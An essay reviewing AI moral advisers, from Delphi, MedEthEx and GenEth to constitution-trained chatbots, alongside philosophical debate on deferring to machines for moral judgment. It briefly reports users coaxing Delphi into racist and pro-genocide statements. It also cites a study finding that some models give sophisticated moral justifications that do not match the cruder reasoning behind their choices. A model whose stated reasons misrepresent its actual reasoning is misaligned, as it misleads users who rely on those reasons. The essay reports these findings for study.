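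Popular judgment is evidence about what is right, but its strength depends on the question. It is probably strong evidence that people shouldn't humiliate their friends for fun, but much weaker evidence about how to treat animals or foreigners, since most of the people answering benefit from the usual view and the animals and foreigners aren't asked. An adviser that answered both questions with equal confidence would be misleading, even if it predicted majority opinion perfectly.

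The builders also have to decide whether the machine should predict people's judgments or make coherent ones. People often judge the same dilemma differently when it is worded differently. Conitzer and colleagues point out that a machine meant for prediction should copy this inconsistency, whereas one meant to be coherent should avoid it.

### Learning from one person

In *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and the computer scientist Oren Etzioni reject both written rules and learning as ways to teach machines ethics. They argue that a car that watches other drivers will learn "not what is ethical, but what is common", such as speeding and tailgating. It would also see very few of the most important choices. In the United States in 2013, there were only 77 injuries and about one death for every 100 million miles driven, so a car might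 have to follow a driver for several lifetimes to see enough serious accidents. AI advisers would have the same difficulty with decisions that people make only once or twice, such as whether to move a parent into a nursing home.

The Etzionis propose that the law should settle the questions society has decided collectively, and that machines should follow their owners' values on the rest. To learn those values, they suggest an "ethics bot", a program that infers a person's moral preferences from thousands of records of what they do. If someone buys recycled paper, drives a Prius and gives money to the Sierra Club, the bot would infer that they care about the environment and set their car to use cleaner fuel and turn off its engine at stops. The Etzionis count Nest's thermostat, which more than a million people had used, as a very simple ethics bot because it learns how warm people like their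 homes and adjusts the heating.

An ethics bot is meant to follow one person's values, so it avoids the problem of whose judgments to combine. But behavior is ambiguous evidence of values. One person turns down the heating to protect the climate and another does it to save money. An adviser can't distinguish them from their thermostat settings alone, but it needs to, because they would want different advice about a cheap flight. A bot that learns from everything a person does also learns from their lapses, as Savulescu and Maslen's observer would.

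Etzioni and Etzioni consider the objection that a bot might copy harmful preferences, such as a habit of speeding past schools. They reply that the law already forbids this, and that society has judged the choices the law leaves to individuals, rightly or wrongly, not to be significantly harmful. This reply works fairly well for driving but badly for moral advice, since most people who want moral advice already know that all their options are legal. Abandoning a sick friend or turning one child against another is legal, but both can do great harm. Lawmakers often leave such choices alone because enforcing a rule would be intrusive or impractical, not because they think the choices are harmless.

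### What became of Delphi

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021, was the most ambitious attempt to teach a machine morality from examples. Users could describe almost any everyday situation in their own words and get a short moral judgment. Oren Etzioni, one of the researchers behind it, had argued four years earlier that there was little need to teach machines ethics.

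In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) explain how they built Delphi. They started with a language model that already had some common sense, for example about the danger of live wires, and trained it on 1.7 million moral judgments, mostly from educated white Americans doing paid online work. Delphi often handled context well. It called killing a bear wrong, killing one to save a child okay, and killing one to please a child wrong. On examples it hadn't seen in training, it matched the workers' judgments 92.8% of the time. GPT-4, without this training, matched them 79.5% of the time.

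According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors soon got Delphi to make racist, sexist and pro-genocide statements, and within days the website added a disclaimer and then terms of use. Some other answers were merely odd. Delphi rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, but spending $15 billion as wasteful.

The researchers later measured Delphi's bias by giving it about 8,000 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property", covering 38 human rights and 213 groups of people. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them, most often those about poor or homeless people. The figure fell to 0.2% when the statements said that people *should* have the right, so some of the disagreement may have been about how the world is. Extra training on problem cases from the public website reduced both figures but did not eliminate the errors.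 Delphi also had little knowledge of other cultures. It rated eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many people find it offensive.

The 92.8% measures agreement with a particular group of Americans, not correctness, and it doesn't show whether Delphi's errors were small. Delphi also gave no reasons beyond a phrase such as "it's rude", so a user couldn't tell whether a surprising answer reflected something important or a mistake. Jiang and colleagues tried to reduce such problems by adding written moral principles. They write that Delphi "certainly is not ready to serve as an authoritative guide" to everyday moral decisions, and they leave open whether any successor should give people moral advice.

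## Advisers that combine principles with learning

Delphi could judge almost any everyday situation but could barely explain its judgments. Written rules let a machine explain every step, but it goes wrong when they leave something out. People who build hybrid advisers hope to avoid both weaknesses by combining principles with cases. The principles give users reasons they can check and set limits that bad examples can't shift. The adviser learns from the cases how much a promise or a patient's pain counts when something else is at stake.

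W. D. Ross's theory has an obvious place for learning. He listed several "prima facie" duties, which can override one another, and relied on intuition to choose between them. Anderson and Anderson, in *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, imagine that you have promised to clean your elderly parents' gutters today. A friend whose car has broken down then asks you for a ride and reminds you that you owe her a favor. Ross's list includes the duties that matter here but no rule for choosing between them. The Andersons add that people tend to favor whichever duty suits them. They thought a computer could find a principle for making such choices by studying cases on which ethicists already agree.

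### A patient refuses treatment

Their medical adviser, MedEthEx, dealt with one dilemma, in which a competent adult patient refuses a treatment and the doctor must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The Andersons took three duties from a standard textbook of medical ethics: respecting the patient's autonomy, not causing or allowing harm, and promoting the patient's welfare. They scored each option on each duty from -2 (a strong violation) to +2 (strong support).

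In one case, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. He understands that he may get complications, which probably won't be severe.

| Duty | Accept the refusal | Try again |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for autonomy | +2 | -1 |
| Avoiding harm | -1 | +1 |
| Promoting welfare | -1 | +1 |

If the machine just added up the scores, trying again would get 1 and accepting the refusal would get 0. But Anderson and Anderson, who took the correct answers from a published discussion of similar cases, say medical ethicists would accept the refusal.

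The scoring scheme allows 18 cases of this kind. The Andersons gave the computer the answers to four of them, and it found a principle that also gave the right answer in the other 14. According to this principle, a doctor should challenge a refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would allow any harm or deprive the patient of a great deal of benefit. The man refusing the antibiotic has made a fully autonomous decision, so the doctor should accept it. The Andersons believe that nobody had stated this principle before, although it was implicit in what ethicists said about cases.

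No set of fixed weights, like those in Savulescu and Maslen's design, could give all the same answers as the principle. Suppose a patient's refusal isn't fully autonomous and would lead to some harm, with no other benefit at stake. Accepting it scores +1 on autonomy and -1 on harm, and trying again scores -1 and +1. Under the principle, the right choice is to try again, so avoiding harm must have more weight than autonomy. Now suppose a fully autonomous refusal would lead to great harm. Accepting it scores +2 and -2, and trying again scores -1 and +2. Under the principle, the right choice is now to accept, but a weighted total gives that answer only if autonomy has at least a third more weight than avoiding harm, which contradicts the first case.

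MedEthEx therefore learned something that a simpler design would have missed. Its principle is easy to apply, but only after someone has told the system whether the refusal is fully autonomous. That is the hardest judgment, and doctors are often unsure about it. For example, a frightened patient may understand every fact and still not be thinking clearly.

### Learning the duties as well

Anderson and Anderson (2014) dropped the fixed list of duties in a later program, *GenEth*. An ethicist enters cases one at a time, names the features that matter in each, says to what degree each option has them, and picks the better option. The program infers the duties from these answers.

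The worked example is a car that can take control from its driver. In one case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object. Taking control is two points worse than leaving her alone for respecting her autonomy and equal in every other way, and the ethicist says to leave her alone. In another case, a driver drifts in and out of his lane with nothing ahead. Taking control is two points better for staying in the lane and two points worse for respecting his autonomy, and the ethicist says to take control.

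GenEth uses inductive logic programming, a type of machine learning that produces logical rules. It looks for the least restrictive principle that matches the ethicist's judgment in every case. It starts with a principle under which either option counts as better than the other, and tightens it until no wrong answer satisfies it. After the first case, an option counts as better unless it is two points worse for autonomy. That principle gives the wrong answer in the case of the drifting driver. So the program adds a second clause, under which an option also counts as better if it is at least one point better for staying in the lane, and adjusts the original clause to fit both cases.

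Sometimes the ethicist gives opposite verdicts on two cases with identical scores. The program flags the contradiction, and the ethicist has to find a feature that distinguishes the cases or use a finer scale. This is a practical way to reach reflective equilibrium, and it is probably the most valuable part of the method, because people easily contradict themselves when they judge cases weeks apart.

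But a principle that fits a few cases perfectly can still fail on the next one. After six driving cases, one clause of GenEth's principle favors any option that better keeps the car in its lane, and another favors any option that better protects people from imminent harm. If a driver swerves out of her lane to avoid a child, the first clause favors forcing her back and the second favors letting her swerve, so each option counts as better than the other. The Andersons expect more cases to refine the principle. Adding a case about a child would solve this problem, but someone has to think of that case first.

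To evaluate the program, the Andersons gave five ethicists 28 dilemmas from four areas and compared their answers with the program's. The ethicists agreed with it in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%, and a majority agreed with it on each dilemma. These figures somewhat overstate the program's performance, because it had already learned from 60% of the dilemmas and one of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed with it every time. Excluding that ethicist, agreement falls to 95 of 112 answers, or about 85%.

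The ethicists disagreed with the program most often about patients who refuse treatment, which was MedEthEx's subject. Anderson and Anderson say that an autonomous system would be less likely to work in such a sensitive area, and that machines shouldn't make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. That limit is sensible for a robot that reminds people to take their pills, but it would rule out much of what people want from an adviser, unless the adviser could respond to disagreement by explaining it. GenEth is well suited to this because it can show whether two ethicists disagree about which features are present, how strongly they are present, or how much they matter. It can also trace its advice to a clause and the clause to the cases behind it, so a doctor who disagrees can see which cases to dispute.

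In the interview *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), the Andersons explained why they preferred a few carefully chosen cases to a mass of data. Michael Anderson doubted that anyone could guarantee ethical behavior from systems that learn from unvetted data. Susan Leigh Anderson objected to copying people at all, since "we are not ideal beings". Their method still copies people, but only ethicists, and only where those ethicists agree.

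### Principles and preferences in a group

*Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* (Greene, Rossi and colleagues, 2016) proposed a more ambitious hybrid, in which people and machines would make decisions together, for example about a patient's treatment. A psychologist, a philosopher and three computer scientists wrote the paper for the main AAAI conference in February 2016. They had not built such a system.

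Greene and colleagues take one idea from research on the brain. Most people feel torn about pushing someone off a footbridge to save five others. One brain system reacts against the killing, another calculates the lives saved, and a third seems to evaluate which response is more reliable. A machine could similarly start with simple rules and rough estimates of harms and benefits, and learn from experience when to rely on each. Greene and colleagues also point to Aristotle's account of equity, the virtue that lets a good judge depart from a law when it would give a terrible result or doesn't cover the case. They leave open how to give a machine this virtue, which is most of what skeptics of the top-down approach think written rules lack.

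*Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly* (Loreggia, Rossi and Venable, 2017) matches moral theories to two ways of representing principles, hard and soft constraints. A hard constraint rules out any option that violates it. A soft constraint can be satisfied to different degrees, and other considerations can override it. Hard constraints suit duties, because an action is permissible if it satisfies all of them and obligatory if no other action does. With soft constraints, each option gets a score for how well it satisfies each constraint, and the builders must choose how to combine the scores. Suppose one therapy scores 0.9 for effectiveness, 0.9 for comfort and 0.2 for respecting the patient's wishes, while another scores 0.6 on all three. The first wins if the machine adds up the scores, as a utilitarian might, but the second wins if the machine judges each therapy by its lowest score, so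 that nothing can make up for a serious moral failing.

Some preferences depend on other choices and are hard to express as numbers. The researchers represent these with conditional preference networks, or CP-nets. Rossi's slides, *Moral Preferences*, give the example of a diner who prefers fish to meat, white wine with fish and red wine with meat. She suggests writing a person's moral ranking as a second network and merging the two, with morality taking priority. Suppose Flora would rather eat salmon than quinoa, wants white wine with salmon and red with quinoa, and thinks quinoa is the more ethical dish. The merged network would recommend quinoa because of her moral view, and red wine because her moral view leaves that choice to her tastes.

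Where ethical principles should enter a decision is less obvious when a group is making it. Greene and colleagues ask whether a group could treat its principles as the preferences of one more voter. If four members of a hospital team wanted the cheapest therapy, although it was much worse for the patient, an ethical fifth voter would lose four to one. Treating the principle as a hard constraint would rule out that therapy before the vote. The researchers favor a process in which preferences can't override ethical principles. Rossi's version combines each member's preferences and moral ranking with principles that the whole group shares.

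Rossi (2016) brought the subject to a conference on the theory of computing with *Ethical Preference-Based Decision Support Systems*. Researchers later developed a way to measure the distance between a person's preferences and a set of ethical principles, so that a machine could check whether the preferences were close enough to follow. In their experiments, reported in *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making*, following the principles didn't make decisions significantly worse by the standard of the person's own preferences. This result is encouraging, but it can't hold for everyone, because someone who badly wants what the principles forbid will have to give something up.

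None of this determines which principles to use. Rossi writes that written rules work only in very narrow domains, that a machine that learns from behavior could miss basic principles, and that finding out people's moral rankings seems even harder than finding out their preferences. She lists how to combine rules with learning as an open question. So in 2016 this group had a good way to store and apply moral views, but did not yet have a way to obtain them.

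### What the surgeon would say if she were wide awake

*How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, by Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua August Skorburg, starts with a transplant surgeon who told them about being woken at 3 a.m. and having a few minutes to decide which patient would get a kidney. He was groggy, couldn't review the charts and presumably liked some patients more than others. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg want a machine to tell such a surgeon what he would have decided if he had been informed, rational and impartial.

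The method extends the Duke group's earlier work on kidney exchange. As before, researchers start by asking which features of a patient should and should not affect the decision, but they ask doctors as well as the public. They remove duplicates, add features that ethicists consider important and check the new list with other participants. In early surveys, nearly everyone said that urgency and time on the waiting list should count and that race, religion and wealth should not, but people disagreed about criminal records and dependent children. The researchers then present pairs of patients in which the accepted features conflict. Participants can choose a patient or flip a coin, and the coin flips show which differences they consider too small to matter. A learning program uses the choices to build a model of each person's judgments.

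The next step is to correct these judgments. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg take the idea from US Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall, who argued that Americans would reject the death penalty if they knew more about it. Researchers could give some participants more information than others and measure how their choices change. In the kidney study, they could have tested how much of the reluctance to choose patients with skin cancer in remission came from ignorance. To detect confusion, they could vary the number of features from three to nine. To reduce bias, they could again leave out features such as race and check whether the model still favors one group. Finally, they could combine the individual models into a model of a hospital or the public.

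This adviser comes closer to an ideal observer than Giubilini and Savulescu's did, because it predicts a corrected reaction rather than only applying the user's stated principles. Its authors call it a hybrid but say "supervised bottom-up" might be more accurate. Its written part lists relevant features but includes no principle for what to do about them.

The corrections also require moral judgment, because someone has to decide which of a participant's reactions to keep as well as measure her values. If she starts to care about a patient's drinking only when she sees nine features, the extra details may have confused her, or they may have shown her why drinking matters in this case. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg admit that these two possibilities can be hard to tell apart.

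They say that the surgeon can be more confident if the machine agrees with him and should think again if it doesn't. Thinking again is good advice, but agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the machine learned from the surgeon himself. Agreement can show that fatigue isn't distorting his judgment tonight, but not that his judgment was right when he was rested.

Lindblom and Gustavsson (2026), in *Computer programs for moral advice*, make three related criticisms of a later version of the method, from the book *Moral AI* by Jana Schaich Borg, Sinnott-Armstrong and Vincent Conitzer. They consider the approach promising but think its builders should collect reasons instead of preferences. Two people might both choose a 30-year-old patient over a 70-year-old, one because the younger patient will probably live longer and the other because the older one has already had a long life.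 Their choices look identical in the data, but they would choose differently if the 30-year-old had only a few years to live. A model that had recorded their reasons could predict this difference.

Second, they argue that deliberation involves more than ranking options. A hospital committee whose members hear each other's arguments may reach a view that none of them held at the start, and a survey of separate individuals can't capture this. Third, the machine predicts a judgment rather than making one. When it names patient B, a tired surgeon may mistake this forecast of his own opinion for a colleague's opinion that B ought to get the kidney.

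The last criticism is about how people use the machine as much as how it works, and clear labeling would partly answer it. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say they don't aim to tell people what is "really and truly moral". The criticism about reasons is more fundamental. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg hope that the features in a model will often match a person's reasons, but the same feature can matter to different people for different reasons, as the two patients show. Collecting reasons is also difficult, because people often make them up after deciding. A good adviser would probably need both kinds of data.

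### How chatbots get their moral views

Current chatbots also combine principles with learning, though in a way that nobody at the 2016 meetings described in detail. A language model first learns to predict text. Because people write so much about what they admire, condemn and regret, it learns a great deal about morality without separate training on it. Its developers then train it on examples of good answers and on feedback. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, and another model learns to predict their preferences, often with the same Bradley-Terry formula that the kidney study used. The developers adjust the chatbot until its answers score well. Lindblom and Gustavsson's complaint applies here too, since a click on the better answer doesn't record why it was better.

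Developers now also write down the values they want a model to have. In 2022 Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own answers according to written principles, and a model also takes over much of the rating from people. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models that reads more like an essay than a list of rules. Anthropic trains Claude to predict and understand it, and uses it to create and grade other training data. OpenAI first published its equivalent, the Model Spec, in 2024 and has revised it repeatedly. OpenAI has also trained models to recall its written safety policies and reason about them before answering.

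Anthropic's constitution for Claude generally favors good judgment over strict rules, for reasons that skeptics of the top-down approach would recognize. Rules can't anticipate every situation and can do harm when followed rigidly. The constitution still prohibits a few actions absolutely, such as helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. It doesn't define "good" or commit Claude to a moral theory. Anthropic wants Claude to treat moral questions as open and to take intuitions seriously as evidence, even when they don't fit a system.

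Claude should therefore be honest with someone who wants moral advice, even about things the person may not want to hear, but respect their right to make their own decisions. Because Claude talks to so many people, Anthropic also wants it to be wary of promoting its own views and to encourage independent thinking. On issues such as abortion, where informed people disagree because their values differ, it should normally present the different positions fairly and not volunteer an opinion. If someone asks for its view, it may decline to share it while admitting that it has one. Claude would have to judge whether Flora's lunch is an issue of this kind.

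OpenAI's approach is more reserved. Under the December 2025 version of the Model Spec, a model should by default answer moral questions by explaining the relevant context, including laws, social norms and cultural differences, without taking a stance. But it should not hesitate to call out violations of fundamental human rights. OpenAI also tells its models not to flatter users or simply agree with them. A model that followed these instructions would tell Flora about the chickens, the carbon and the main moral arguments, and leave the choice to her. This is close to the Andersons' rule that machines shouldn't decide where ethicists disagree. Both have the drawback that people who already know both sides may want help choosing.

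These systems broadly resemble what Greene and colleagues proposed. A few hard constraints rule some things out, softer principles guide the rest, and the systems learn the judgment needed to apply them. Language models also provide much of the general understanding that the 2016 proposal lacked, such as the ability to recognize a lie.

The differences matter most when someone wants to check the advice. The 2016 researchers expected the principles to be built into the program, as they are in Horty's default logic, so that an engineer could see which one had produced a decision. A constitution works mainly by influencing training. Flora can read it and ask the chatbot for reasons, but she can't trace the answer to a particular sentence the way a doctor could trace GenEth's advice to a clause and a case. For their principles, the Andersons relied on agreement among ethicists, and the Duke group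 on surveys of the public and doctors. Anthropic and OpenAI consult outsiders, but each company decides what its document says.

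## Why some philosophers would not defer to any machine on moral questions

Moral deference means accepting a moral judgment because someone or something else made it, without seeing the reasons oneself. *Deference to Moral Testimony and (In)Authenticity* (Brick, 2024) introduces the puzzle of moral deference with two examples. Believing a friend who says it is raining seems just as good as going to the window, but many people find it odd to believe that eating meat is wrong only because a friend said so. The puzzle is why people shouldn't take someone's word on a moral question when they take a doctor's word about a drug every day.

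The puzzle about moral deference would remain even if builders solved every technical problem. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines an app that answers moral questions the way a map app gives directions. He assumes that moral questions have objective answers and that some people know them. He thinks that even if everyone knew the app was reliable, there would be something wrong, or at least less than ideal, about people who simply deferred to it.

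Howell's objection to relying on a moral advice app depends on what the user asks it. He sees little wrong with relying on it for facts, such as whether chickens suffer. He is somewhat uneasy about a user who has it weigh her own values for her, as Savulescu and Maslen's adviser would. He is most troubled by a user who asks it what to value.

Doubts about reliability don't fully explain this unease. Howell imagines losing his memory and finding out what he used to think his wife's name was. He should probably believe that this is her name. But if he had forgotten his moral views and learned that he used to think abortion was wrong, it would seem problematic to adopt that belief on his former self's authority, even though he has no particular reason to suspect his former self of lying or of being a worse judge than he is now.

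### Knowing that something is wrong and understanding why

In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) explains the oddness by distinguishing knowledge from understanding. You can learn from someone else that an act is wrong without grasping why. Hills treats moral understanding as a set of abilities. If Flora understands why she shouldn't order the chicken, she can follow an explanation and give one in her own words. She can also work out the verdict from the reasons, and the reasons from the verdict, both in this case and in similar ones. A bare verdict from an app wouldn't give her these abilities.

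Understanding also affects how much credit people deserve. Kant described a shopkeeper who gives customers the right change out of self-interest. Hills adds one who means well but gives the right change only because someone told him to. She thinks his action is right but lacks moral worth because he isn't responding to the reasons that make it right.

Howell disagrees. If Sally learns from her priest that lying is wrong, she can afterwards tell the truth because lying is wrong, not because the priest said so. That seems a perfectly good motive. But Sally may still be unable to say what is wrong with lying, which is what worries Hills.

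Hills allows that people with poor moral judgment may do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. In her analogy, a temperate person would stop after one glass of wine, but someone who can't stop shouldn't try to do the same. *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a blog post, adds that even if relying on testimony is less than ideal, people wouldn't necessarily understand more by ignoring it when it is reliable.

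Howell thinks understanding is only part of what deference leaves out. His character Urkel knows moral theory thoroughly but has no moral intuitions. Urkel asks the Google Morals app whether causing unnecessary pain is bad, and once he learns that it is, he can explain everything that follows. Another character, Ursula, can explain very little, but she reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it. Howell thinks Ursula has something important that Urkel lacks. In a virtuous person, beliefs, feelings and motives support each other, while a belief taken from an app may stay isolated. For example, a man might accept the app's answer that he ought to give money away, but resent every payment.

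Hills replies that beliefs people reach by themselves can be isolated too. Someone may "just see" that helping the needy is right yet not care much about it. A true belief taken on trust could also be the first step toward a more integrated outlook, as it can be for children, who all begin by taking other people's word about right and wrong.

### When deferring is the better choice

Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, argues that there is nothing special about moral deference. She describes a couple planning a wedding who wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more. They would benefit if it were, so they distrust their own judgment and ask a friend. Sliwa sees nothing wrong with accepting the friend's answer. Thinking further might even be a mistake, because the couple could talk themselves into the convenient conclusion.

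Another good reason to defer is that some people make certain moral distinctions better than others, just as some doctors read X-rays better than others. A white student who firmly opposes racism may still do well to trust a minority classmate who says a joke is racist.

Sliwa thinks the odd cases are odd for other reasons. If a man phones a friend to ask whether he should ruin his new suit to save a drowning child, it is shocking that he doesn't already know, but since he doesn't, he is right to ask. A woman who always consults her mother so that she can blame her later has a bad motive. Thoughtful people disagree about eating meat, so a friend who is usually reliable may not be reliable on that question. Similarly, if experts disagree about whether a painting is a Monet, its owner can't settle the matter by choosing one of them.

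In *Moral Deference*, David Enoch argues that people have a duty, other things being equal, to minimize their risk of doing wrong. He concludes that deferring to an expert who is more likely than you to be right can be admirable and even required.

These arguments apply to a machine if it is a better judge than the user on the question being asked. The wedding couple might reasonably consult one that did not tend to take their side. But Sliwa's point about controversy is a strong reason not to accept a chatbot's bare verdict on Flora's lunch, because another company's chatbot might have told her the opposite.

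Philosophers disagree about whether the unease would remain if a machine were clearly better than people. According to *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer*, moral deference looks suspicious because it usually means deferring to someone no better placed to judge than oneself. If so, the suspicion should fade as a machine proves more reliable, but Howell expects it to remain. Nobody has used anything like Google Morals, so intuitions about it may come from experience with ordinary advisers, who are often wrong.

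### Advice from something that has never lived

Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, gives a reason for doubt that is specific to machines. In his example, Adam's father Zack is in a coma after a car accident. Zack would probably survive with further treatment and live another decade with a reduced quality of life. If Adam tells the doctors to stop, Zack will most likely die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app that was trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists and that accurately predicts what a panel of experts would advise. He follows its advice and sleeps soundly.

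Sparrow thinks Adam is foolish and shallow. He compares him with Brian, who uses an app to calculate mortgage payments, and Charles, who follows a mechanic's advice about a noisy engine. Nobody would call Brian or Charles shallow. Sparrow draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita to explain the difference:

1. Anyone with the right skills could solve Brian's or Charles's problem for him, and it wouldn't matter who did.
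2. Adam's dilemma belongs to Adam. Whatever advice he follows, any remorse will be about his own decision. How he thinks also matters in itself, since being shallow or sentimental about his father's life is one way of getting the decision wrong.
3. Moral advice therefore gets part of its force from the person giving it. The most valuable advice comes from people who have faced something similar and whose lives and manner show that they mean what they say. The same words can be profound when they say them and banal on a tea towel.
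4. A machine has no such life, and no face or body that could show whether it is serious. Nobody could distinguish a wise machine from a foolish one.
5. So a machine can advise Adam only in the way that a book can. It may help him frame his choice, but it has no moral authority.

Sparrow thinks Adam could choose wrongly, and that Adam couldn't make his choice right by approving of it. So Sparrow isn't claiming that ethics is a matter of opinion.

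Adam can't hand over his responsibility to an app, but he can't hand it over to a wise aunt either, and Sparrow accepts that asking people for advice can be a way of taking a decision seriously. Much of Adam's foolishness also comes from how he uses the app. He would seem equally shallow if he had phoned the ethicists themselves, accepted their verdict without asking for reasons and slept just as well. Suppose instead that the app had shown him that his father Zack, a utilitarian philosopher, argued for helping the greatest number but often put his own family first. If Adam had then stayed up wondering whether the arguments or the behavior better showed what his father would want, few people would call him shallow. The example is therefore better evidence against thoughtless deference than against machines.

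An anonymous advice column is a good test of the claim that advice depends on the adviser's life. Suppose a reader asks whether to move her mother into a nursing home. The columnist observes that the reader has described what her brother and her husband want, but not what her mother wants. The reader can see that this is true and important without knowing anything about the columnist, and it would be just as useful if a machine had written it. Now suppose the columnist adds that she moved her own mother into a home and has never regretted it. This should influence the reader only if it is true, and she would be right to feel cheated if a machine had written it, because a machine has no mother.

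Sparrow's account also applies to strangers and books. The reader could judge from a stranger's face and voice whether he was serious, but would have to trust that his story was true. A memoir by someone who had to decide about a parent's life support can have the kind of authority Sparrow describes because its author lived through the decision, while a textbook can't, even if it contains a better argument.

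Sparrow is therefore right about advice that rests on experience, because a machine can report experience but can't have it. His argument is much weaker against advice that a user can assess for herself. He accepts that the value of theoretical advice doesn't depend on its source, although he thinks such advice often leaves people unmoved. People can also compare machines by the considerations each one identifies, as the participants in Kilov and colleagues' study did. And limiting a machine to the role of a book restricts it less if it can answer Adam's questions about his own father.

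### Could a machine be a moral expert?

Sparrow denies that there is any ethical expertise for a machine to learn. Rodríguez-López and Rueda (2023), in *Artificial moral experts*, defend moral expertise against four objections. The first is that there are no objective moral truths to be expert about. They reply that film critics can be better or worse without objective truths about films. The second is that moral philosophers disagree. Rodríguez-López and Rueda think people exaggerate this disagreement, and recommend consulting more than one expert, as patients often do. The third is that everyone can tell right from wrong, and they reply that some people are still better at it. Finally, they argue that asking an expert is compatible with autonomy, because people choose whom to ask and can usually understand the reasons they hear.

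They adopt a definition on which a moral expert knows what people ought to do, or can at least help them see what they have good moral reasons to do. They think a machine could meet the second part. They don't try to settle whether a machine can understand anything, because users can come to understand a mistake in their own reasoning once a machine points it out.

This is a sensible account of how a machine could be useful, but it sets a low standard for expertise, since a printed list of good questions might also help people see their reasons more clearly. In other fields, people can take an expert's word when they can't follow the argument. Rodríguez-López and Rueda accept that deferring to a human expert is sometimes wise, but they concede a good deal to Hills and Sparrow because the machine they have in mind gives no verdicts to defer to.

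*Black Box Deployed*, a recent paper on language models, proposes judging them by "moral concordance", meaning that their answers stay within the range of what people could ethically defend. It leaves open whether this is enough to trust a model's verdicts when nobody understands the model's reasons.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that it is risky to infer moral competence from a language model's good answers, as people do when a person judges many cases well. Good answers don't show that the model has the understanding or concern that normally grounds moral judgment. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), a study of 13 models, proposes that models may be engaged in "moral ventriloquism", meaning that they learn from their training how mature moral reasoning sounds, without the development that leads people to it. Some of the models gave sophisticated justifications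 for choices that fitted a much cruder kind of reasoning.

This is a bigger problem for someone who defers than for someone who checks. Flora can still assess a chatbot's stated reasons, as she could with Klincewicz's machine, even if those reasons didn't produce its answer. If she defers to it, she relies on a process that the stated reasons may not describe.

Hills's account makes moral understanding easier to study, because researchers can test many of the abilities she lists. They can ask a model to explain a verdict, then change the case and see whether it draws the right conclusion. A model that passed might be a lot like Urkel, able to explain its verdicts without feeling anything. Howell thinks Urkel is deficient as a moral agent, but that isn't obviously a reason to ignore his advice.

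### Showing and telling

Brick's example of the rain also suggests a way to take advice without deferring. Your friend could point to the window instead of telling you about the weather. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, use this difference to distinguish two designs. An "authority machine" gives users moral advice to accept and follow. An "inspiration machine" gives them something to think about so they can reach their own conclusion.

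Inspiration doesn't require a reliable source. In one of their examples, a biologist's colleague jokes, as he always does, that she messed up the statistics in her new paper. She thinks back and realizes that she really did, though he knew nothing about it. A machine could likewise prompt Flora to notice a good reason even if it had no beliefs, sincerity or life history, so most of Sparrow's argument doesn't apply to this design.

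Landes and colleagues add an argument from the philosopher Iskra Fileva to Hills's and Howell's reasons for avoiding deference. She argues that people owe it to their community to use their own moral judgment, because communities are more likely to find moral truths when many people think about them. In her view, those who only defer are free-riding on everyone else's effort. This argument seems especially strong against deferring to a popular machine. If millions of people deferred to the same system, they would share its mistakes, and fewer people would be able to notice them.

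Whether a machine counts as an inspiration machine depends on how users treat its output, not on whether it asks questions. "Are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" can imply a verdict, while a plain statement about the doctrine of double effect might start someone thinking. This makes the machine difficult to design, because users must take it seriously enough to think about its output without simply obeying it. The biologist would have checked her statistics more readily if a trained statistician had sincerely asked about them. So an inspiration machine needs some reputation after all, though only for raising points worth considering.

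Landes and colleagues judge machines by whether they improve people's moral motivation. Many people want advice for a more immediate reason, to avoid a serious mistake. Deferring to a machine may help them more with that, because it can give them conclusions they couldn't have reached alone.

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (2026), Landes, Francis and Everett apply a similar distinction to language models. Someone who is convinced by a model's reasons may grow morally and intellectually, while someone who defers to it may stop growing or even lose understanding.

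### An assistant that asks questions

Lara and Deckers had already designed a machine of the inspiring kind, which they called a Socratic assistant. Neither the user nor the designers give it a list of values to start from. The user proposes an answer to a moral problem, the assistant questions it, and the user makes the final decision.

The assistant would check whether the user's judgment depends on a false factual claim, an unclear word or a bad inference. It would tell her about relevant debates in moral philosophy and warn her if her view differed greatly from common opinion. Like Savulescu and Maslen's machine, it would monitor whether she was tired or hungry. Once she had decided, it could advise her on how to carry out her decision.

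Suppose Flora says she will have the chicken because eating meat is natural. The assistant might ask what she means by "natural", and whether a factory farm counts. If she answers that people have always eaten meat, it might ask whether she approves of everything people have always done. If she replies that tradition still counts for something, it could ask how much, given that she has also said she hates to see animals suffer. It might also point out that she hasn't eaten since breakfast, which could be affecting her judgment. Flora may still order the chicken, but she will better understand her reasons and their weak points.

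Lara and Deckers didn't build the assistant. According to Rodríguez-López and Rueda, Lara later suggested a hybrid system that would learn from users' reactions. He pointed to IBM's Project Debater as an example of the technology. Language models can now hold this kind of conversation, which removes one of the main practical obstacles.

The assistant gives no verdicts, but to be reliable it must still get the facts right and recognize real contradictions. It must also recognize which considerations matter, which requires moral judgment. If it always asked Flora about the chicken's suffering and never about the farm workers' wages, it could influence her as much as a verdict would, and less visibly, because she can't easily check for questions it leaves out. In effect, she would be deferring to it about what deserves her attention.

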